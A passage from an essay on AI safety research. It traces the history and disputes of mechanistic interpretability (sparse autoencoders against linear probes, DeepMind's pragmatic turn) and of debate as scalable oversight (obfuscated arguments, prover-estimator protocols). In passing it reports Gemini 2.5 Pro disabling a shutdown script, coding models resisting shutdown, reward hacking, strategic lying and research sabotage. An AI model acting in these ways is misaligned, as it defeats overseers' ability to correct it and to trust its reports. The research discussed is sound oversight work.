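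His conviction clearly gave the agenda continuity across three employers. It is harder to show that the agenda was ever close to ending, because all three paid him to work on it. Agent foundations faced a much harsher test when its researchers lost their salaries.

### Superposition

The car detector also showed why the agenda would be difficult. The network assembled a fairly clean car neuron, then spread the information about cars over several neurons in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs. Many neurons in real networks respond to unrelated things in this way, so a list of what each neuron does would not explain the network.

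*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), with Olah as the corresponding author, explained the mixing as a way for a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it can work if few of the features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the network needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the others, so that A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To measure a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the matching numbers in the feature's direction and adds up the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values.

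Errors appear when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure only 0.5. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the next layer receives nothing. Researchers call this interference. It causes few errors when features are rare. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain two or more.

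*Toy Models of Superposition* used small ReLU networks and artificial data, and found the same tradeoff. Rare features allowed more compression, but compression caused interference that the network had to filter out. This compression also makes single neurons hard to read. In the example, the first neuron goes up for A and down for both B and C, so its value alone does not show which features are present.

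### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that takes a model's activations at one point, x, and converts them into a much longer list of numbers, f. It then rebuilds the activations from that list as closely as it can. Each number in f is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will stand for one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

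loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and no latent can be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild everything perfectly using latents that mean nothing to a person. The penalty puts a price on every active latent, so training favours solutions in which only a few are active at a time.

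The standard penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of the features it finds. In the two-neuron layer, suppose λ is 0.1, the autoencoder has found the right three directions, and only A is present. Setting A's latent to 1 gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.1. Setting it to 0.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a slightly lower loss of 0.0975. Some later designs avoid this problem by counting the active latents instead of adding up their sizes.

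A worse problem is that either kind of penalty can favor latents that don't match the concepts the model uses. When A and B occur together, the autoencoder can use both latents at a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 0.2. A single extra latent for "A and B together" would rebuild the same activations with a penalty of 0.1. If the pair is common enough, training may produce the combined latent even though the model handles A and B separately. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts.

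At first, sparse autoencoders looked like a breakthrough. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used them to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Olah was again a co-author. Other groups and many junior researchers rushed to extend the method. In an early progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

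### What the sceptics said

Stephen Casper of MIT argued in a 2023 series of posts that researchers should judge interpretability tools as an engineer would, by whether they solve real problems better than the alternatives. He belonged to the field he was criticising, and thought mechanistic interpretability had little to show by that standard because so much of it explained toy problems or hand-picked examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed what the field had yet to solve, and its co-authors included Casper, Nanda and two Anthropic researchers, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey.

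Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued more broadly against the safety case for interpretability in a 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He reviewed the ways interpretability might reduce risk and found most of them unconvincing. He thought that detecting deception by inspecting a model's internals was infeasible, and that other ways to prevent deception were more practical.

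Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubted that ambitious mechanistic interpretability was technically possible. He and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large networks are complex systems, which nobody should expect to reduce to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. Hendrycks also seems to be the commenter who blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah. The commenter said they had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems because of these doubts, and called the later disappointment "entirely foreseeable".

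Potts answered the argument from complexity by saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Researchers can also rerun a network with one number changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But biologists have mostly succeeded by understanding parts of organisms well enough to intervene. The comparison is therefore a good reason to study networks, but a rather weak reason to expect to explain one completely.

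Potts had less to say against the charge he called the hardest-hitting, that the work had not made AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people found the problem by watching the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions, without using circuits or features. Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to.

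Researchers also risked believing explanations too soon. As an example, Nanda told Wiblin about an experiment in which David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced a fact in its memory. But later work found that if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. The edit seems to have drowned out the old fact without removing it. Nanda thought the original work was good but had at first been interpreted too confidently.

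### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a realistic task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. To make a linear probe, researchers collect a model's activations on examples from two labelled groups and find the direction that best separates the groups. The method is old, easy to use and takes little compute.

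The team chose a version of the task that it thought would favour sparse autoencoders. A probe with thousands of parameters can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training set of 4,046 prompts mixed harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to drop its refusals. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. A separate test set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. All the activations came from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model.

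The researchers scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted it and classified new prompts of the same kind well, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

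The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations to see what information the autoencoders had discarded. On familiar prompts, the probes' scores fell by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar prompts, they fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the ones trained further on chat. So some of the information a classifier needs for unfamiliar prompts was in the part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to rebuild.

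The result on one task could have been a fluke, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, covered 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. It tested whether a practitioner who already had five standard methods would gain by adding sparse autoencoders. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on held-out data. When examples were plentiful and balanced, they picked a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than with the five standard methods alone.

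They then made the conditions harder, with as few as two training examples, very uneven groups or up to half the labels wrong. On average, sparse autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of them. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, such as being in another language, ordinary probes usually generalised better.

These researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare them with. This happened even with finding flaws in a dataset, a task that seemed made for sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had noticed from a latent for question marks that only their harmless examples contained questions, a flaw that would have spoiled the experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues found they could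 expose similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

The tests are limited evidence against ambitious interpretability. People who train a probe already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, while the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. "Harmful intent" may also not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no short list of latents for it. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and said that their results alone would not have made them change direction. They were persuaded because other groups had found similar failures when using sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge, and because clear successes were so hard to find. They stopped prioritising basic research on the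 method but kept it as a tool.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By July 2025 Nanda no longer expected anyone to understand advanced models deeply and reliably before companies deployed them. He told Wiblin that he had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being hugely important, and now thought it had a high chance of being moderately important. A method that explained 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%, so he wanted interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards.

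His team announced its change of goal that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason it gave was that models had become much more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, such as recognising when they were being tested. The other was that complete reverse-engineering still looked far away after several years of work.

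The team listed obstacles that better autoencoders might not remove. Features can be in superposition across several layers. Modern models write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use outside tools, so explaining one pass through the network explains only a fraction of what they do. Networks also show self-repair, meaning that when researchers switch off one part to see what it contributes, other parts can compensate, making the experiment's result misleading. Overall, the team saw networks as having some clear structure that accounts for the main lines of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress on the clear structure but very little on the tail.

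It proposed organising work around proxy tasks, which researchers can carry out and score on today's models as stand-ins for what they will need to do on future ones. For example, if researchers will eventually need to uncover hidden goals in powerful systems, a team can train a hidden goal into a current model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. It advised researchers to try the simplest methods first and build complicated ones only when those fail. It also advised those who prefer to explore freely to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm their findings.

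The team's leading example was the Anthropic audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers restored a broken safety test by subtracting a direction for the model's awareness of being evaluated. The best direction came from the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although a year earlier Nanda's team would have predicted that they would make such steering easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said the ambitious approach had been useless for that job.

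Another example did not use a model's internals. Researchers had found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. The conclusion may not extend to other models, since another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

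Both examples are good evidence that people can do useful safety work with partial understanding, but they can't show that it will always be enough, because the future systems that worry people most may hide what they are doing. The pragmatists acknowledge that a proxy can mislead, and give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". Such a detector would get an excellent score and then miss every strategic lie.

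### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by adding lines that print a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argued that if users know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails.

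Gao had been a leading author of earlier research on sparse autoencoders but had since changed his approach. Ordinary networks connect nearly every neuron in a layer to every neuron in the next, which makes their circuits tangled. His team trained new language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

He measured progress against a well-known 2022 result that explained how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and it left out another major type of component. Gao's team explained behaviour of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The behaviour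 persisted when they replaced the activity of everything outside their smaller circuit with its average over general text, a somewhat stricter test than the earlier one.

This is progress on the technical claim that people can understand circuits. But Gao's team built its models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one. Gao guesses that his methods could be extended to existing models, but accepts that the current approach cannot scale to the size of the most advanced ones. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, then use what he learns to attempt GPT-2.

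One commenter pressed him on what full understanding could mean, since no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If the aim is only to be able to answer any particular question given enough time, the person must still show that nothing elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong, which requires the same detail. If answers can be well supported but not certain, it is no longer obvious how ambitious interpretability differs from the pragmatic kind. This is a strong objection to the goal of full understanding, but a weaker one to a programme of making explanations steadily more complete and testing them more strictly.

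Another commenter made a better argument for ambitious interpretability than the debugger comparison. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and use it to change or select models. The more developers do this, the more likely they are to end up with models that behave badly without producing the signal. Understanding why the behaviour arises might let them correct the cause. If this pressure is likely to be severe, that is a reason to put more weight on deep understanding, even if it takes longer.

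Others objected to how the DeepMind team wanted people to choose their research. One commenter wrote that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to say in advance how their theories would be useful, and that requiring results within ten years would have ruled them out. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team agreed that the objection might be right, and said its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field should do. It claimed that interpretability already attracted too many people who preferred undirected work.

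The work of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supports both sides. The team produced the Sonnet 4.5 result that the pragmatists admire, but it began by wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Only then did they turn this into measurable tasks. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

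Anthropic also still does work closer to Olah's original aim. Its circuit-tracing method follows chains of features through large models, and Gao describes it as trading some rigour for scale. Nanda's team counts one of its findings, that a model plans ahead while writing, as a success. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That target is demanding, but a collection of imperfect tools could meet it without anyone explaining a whole network.

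A third group rejects the choice between the two camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) credits the pragmatists with grounding their work in real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps miss something. Some researchers now train one language model to describe another's activations in plain words. The descriptions are easy to use, but the describing model is itself a black box. It may report thoughts that the activations do not contain, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

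### How much can researchers explain?

Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much of a large model's computation these methods explain. Researchers can measure reconstruction error, but they don't know how to convert it into an amount of understanding. An autoencoder could rebuild most of the model's activity and miss the part that matters, as happened on a small scale with the unfamiliar prompts in DeepMind's test. Larger autoencoders also find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so that error is not just noise.

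*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests its author can think of. One such test would replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and check that the model still worked as well as before. Researchers use weaker tests because those can distinguish one method from another. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which has its own programme for explaining networks, published a collection of models that it described as uninterpreted. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, which makes it vastly smaller than today's leading models.

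Gao treats the zeros as a sign of how much room there is to improve, while Nanda's team at DeepMind treats similar facts as a reason to work on something else. They agree about most of the evidence but disagree about how long a method should go without practical results before people move on, and about whether anyone will need complete understanding in the end. The disagreement depends heavily on how much time they expect to have. Nanda's team thinks general AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it especially values work that could be useful by then. One of Gao's supporters would call a direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

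### Did either side ignore the evidence?

Nanda's team responded to evidence even though it partly undercut the team's earlier work, which is close to the behaviour Lakatos asked for. The team had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoders to generalise better, but found that they mostly did worse. It published the result, told others that the field was probably investing too much in the method, and moved its own people off it.

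The team's experiments only partly supported its change of approach, though. They tested sparse autoencoders, mostly on tasks where people already knew what they wanted to find, and did not test whether some other method could reverse-engineer a network. The case for the change therefore also relied on the team's judgements about the remaining obstacles, the time available and the value of partial understanding. The team acknowledged that it could not rule out that the ambitious goal would work with time and investment, and said the best argument for the new approach was that it seemed to be having more effect.

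Among those who stayed, at least Gao did not ignore the evidence either. He reports the scores of zero, says that full understanding may be impossible, and has moved to a different method that gave simpler circuits under a stricter test. The weakness in his position is that he names no result that would make him stop. If progress means doing better on tests that always have room for improvement, an agenda can keep making progress without ever explaining a model that anyone uses. Nanda's team had a similar experience with its autoencoder scores in 2024.

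An interpretable GPT-1 could supply the missing condition. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters and people once used it for real language tasks, and sceptics could help judge whether someone has explained it. Gao presented this as a hope and gave no date.

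## How did debate outlast its discouraging results?

Debate gives a model an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes and, unlike interpretability, doesn't require looking inside the model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. By 2020, researchers there had found that a dishonest debater could often win with an argument whose flaw nobody could locate, and they had no fix for it. Geoffrey Irving still went on to work on debate at three more institutions.

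### The game

Two AI agents, which can be copies of one model, receive the same question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, so training pushes both towards whatever persuades the judge against a strong opponent. After training, developers can skip the debate and use an agent's opening answer.

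In one example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not every fact about the two places. But either agent would have argued differently if that had helped its case, so the outcome of the debate is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

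Debate relies on it being harder to lie successfully than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues called this their central claim and said that only experiments could show whether it held in a particular setting.

### What a second debater adds

Debate's proponents drew theoretical support from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, like the traders in logical induction. Here, the running time is measured against the length of the question. On its own, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one agent can give it a solution to check, it can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify but may be very hard to find.

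With two opposed agents, the judge's verdict H on a question q answers a longer chain of conditions:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob says, turn after turn, until the judge sides with her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

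Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. They keep halving, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

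The theorem assumes a judge who gets the last small question right and debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues knew that human judges would fall short of this, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and may lose track of a long debate about unfamiliar concepts. No one knew whether training would settle on honest play, either. Two agents might both become honest, lose the ability to catch lies, and then start lying again because it would work.

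The assumption of unlimited computing power proved more damaging. Bob can tell which half is wrong only if he knows how many primes each half contains. If he knows only that Alice's total is wrong, he has to guess.

The 2018 experiment could not test this. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dishonest agent had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that rule, the debate scores fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The result supports the central claim in a game where each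 agent makes two or three moves and neither can lie about a pixel.

### Obfuscated arguments

Irving hired Beth Barnes to OpenAI, where she and Christiano replaced the AI agents with people. *Debate update* describes their debates about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. The first paid judges were often inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano switched to people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

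The researchers looked for ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For instance, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and decided later what they had meant. Under the new rules, an opponent could question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and had not seen the rest of the debate. People can't be copied, so in the human version a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered instead.

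They found no rule that stopped the last tactic. Suppose a liar's argument rests on 100 steps, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the liar replies that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it. A judge who checks one step at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. Checking 90 steps would find it 90% of the time, but then the debate would save the judge almost no work.

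Rejecting every long argument would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After checking 50 of its 100 steps and finding no error, the judge should still think there is a one in three chance that the argument contains a false step.

Liars can produce such arguments without knowing much about the subject. To defend a false claim F, a liar picks some claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong, but a debater who can't determine whether A is true can't say which. The liar can defend each assertion in the same way, doubling the number of assertions each round. Seven rounds give 128 assertions, of which exactly one is false.

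The same thing happens with large numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. A liar who insists that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no factor lies in each one. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for the numbers used in encryption. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

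The evidence was limited because only a small group of people played these debates. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, the finding contradicted the central claim of 2018 in natural language, the setting debate was meant for. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The new finding was that ordinary people could deliberately exploit this with arguments that looked honest.

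It also removed most of debate's theoretical advantage. With the cross-examination rule, the researchers had extended the original result from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which covers questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial computing power, a judge can trust only answers in a class called MA. In that class, a single prover writes out a proof of manageable length, and a fast judge checks it using random numbers.

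This is a serious restriction because experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. A physicist may be rightly 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts that took years to acquire. An argument for the same answer in steps that a layperson can verify may be unmanageably long, and the physicist's instincts may not help to find an error in it. A capable model could likewise know more than it can prove to a layperson.

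Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer by debate. Irving and his later collaborators took the first route. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said he had not fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier.

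### Later experiments

Most later experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, a design that Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that their human judges could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

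In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters on a similar reading task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, and weaker language models reached 76% as judges. Without help or the text, the humans scored 60% and the models 48%.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, widened the range of tasks to include mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as the judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but gave mixed results on the other tasks. Those mixed results matter for scalable oversight because future supervisors may have all the relevant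 information and still fail to understand it.

The reading experiments were poorly suited to detecting obfuscation, because an honest debater who has the story can usually expose a lie by quoting the passage that disproves it. The mathematics and logic tasks could in principle have exposed the problem, since a long derivation can hide an error from both sides, but only with models that could build and sustain such arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that even in 2026, models arguing back and forth lost accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. On his account, the absence of obfuscated arguments from experiments with models is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

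Researchers have since moved from judging debates to training on them. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but found no such benefit from training a lone adviser to persuade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) builds on Arnesen's code and, as its title indicates, finds a benefit when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards, which is the setting that matters most for scalable oversight.

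When an AI judge supplies the reward in training, a model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made this less common. Remaining work includes making judges harder to exploit and extending the method to "fuzzy" tasks, where no program can score the answer. AI developers have also started to use methods related to debate. For example, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

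Training experiments are a better way to look for obfuscation than the earlier tests. A debater trained to win has an incentive to discover the tactic, and if researchers can score the answers automatically, they would see judges start to pick wrong ones. A convincing test would also need long arguments and debaters matched evenly enough that the honest one might fail to find the flaw. The standard for passing should be very high reliability. Beating a baseline shows that debate is useful, but Khan's human judges, at 88% accuracy, still picked the wrong answer in about one debate in eight.

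### Two repairs

The first theoretical repair was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Irving co-wrote at DeepMind. In its version of debate, the honest side can win with a limited amount of computation, whatever its opponent does. In return, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge, rather than zoom in on part of it. The opponent can then check each step, and the judge needs to look only at the one in dispute.

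This works well for the 100-step argument because an honest opponent can check all 100 steps. It works less well when the full argument is enormous. An AI programmer proposing a large change to a piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original game was supposed to avoid this work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back zooming in and changed the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, the human judge decides what is true. If Alice named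 the direction of Bob's error correctly, she earns more the further he was from the truth.

The change makes the liar's ignorance work against her. Take the 100 steps again, with one false step that neither side can find, and treat them for simplicity as a single round. Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice has no better information, so she picks a step at random and says that Bob's number is too low. If the step is true, as happens 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01. If it is false, she loses 0.99. On average she gains

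0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice also gains nothing by saying "too high". Under the old rules, she won unless Bob found the flaw, but now she has to find an error in Bob's numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth, and that he doesn't need much more effort than she does.

An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob might lie about the probabilities. The rewards therefore grow each round. Bob can keep giving false estimates for a while, but eventually he or the human judge has to give a true answer, and Alice's reward at that point exceeds all her earlier losses.

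### The price of stability

The protection for honest provers holds only for stable arguments. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob again gives each a 99% chance, so he is only one percentage point off on each. If he also says that no two errors can occur together, the 100 separate 1% chances add up to certainty that one step fails, and he can completely reject the true conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. It is much smaller when the conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

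Alice needs only one stable argument for her case. If she has none, she loses even when she is right, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. They add that developers could detect the failure, since Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

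The defence suits science and law, where evidence accumulates, better than it suits proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole. It may not even suit the physics problems that first exposed the difficulty. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for these, the arguments too became long trees in which many single errors could each invalidate the conclusion, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a small point to favour the honest side.

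The protocol faced other objections. Alice must be able to answer every subquestion that her argument raises, and an expert who relies on intuition may not be able to. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten, so each round can have only a few. The guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the one Alice has already chosen. The first version of the main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

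Those three and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind then removed some of the other weaknesses. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random, with carefully chosen odds. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when most do not. She must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so one random pick catches her about 26% of the time, and ten independent picks about 95% of the time. If she claimed only 50 of the 99, a single false report could be enough to swing the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it.

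Honesty is now the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, on every question and not just on average. The method can also greatly reduce the checking needed. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims and the debate goes five levels deep, there are about 9.5 billion final subclaims, but when ρ is 4 at each level, the number of debates needed to catch a lie is on the order of 4⁵, or roughly a thousand.

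Li and colleagues, who support debate, also proved a negative result that is unusually clear for a theoretical agenda. Theorists have so far modelled human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no to any question. Under that assumption, no protocol can do substantially better on any given problem than the one Li and colleagues propose. Extending debate to more fragile arguments will therefore require a further assumption about how people judge, such as a pattern linking their answers to related questions.

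### A safety case with gaps

Irving had meanwhile become chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where researchers asked what else would have to be true for debate to make a real system safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, answered in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

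- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent stays mostly honest while the company uses it, because training continues.
- The company uses it where occasional errors do little harm.

Each claim leaves a gap. An agent could preserve a bad habit by avoiding the moves that training would reward, so the first claim needs assurance that the agent explores its options. Obfuscated arguments and consistent mistakes by human judges threaten the second claim. The third depends on catching a decline in honesty before it does damage. The fourth excludes any use in which one well-chosen lie could be catastrophic, but people worry about superintelligent systems largely because of such uses. Buhl and colleagues presented these gaps as research problems whose solution could make the argument convincing, and did not claim that debate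 could already support a safety case.

In the sketch, even a perfect protocol would address only part of the second claim, because the theorems describe what happens once the debaters play well and don't show whether training a neural network would make them do so. Resolution, Irving's new nonprofit, concedes that a method like debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe outcomes.

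### From OpenAI to Resolution

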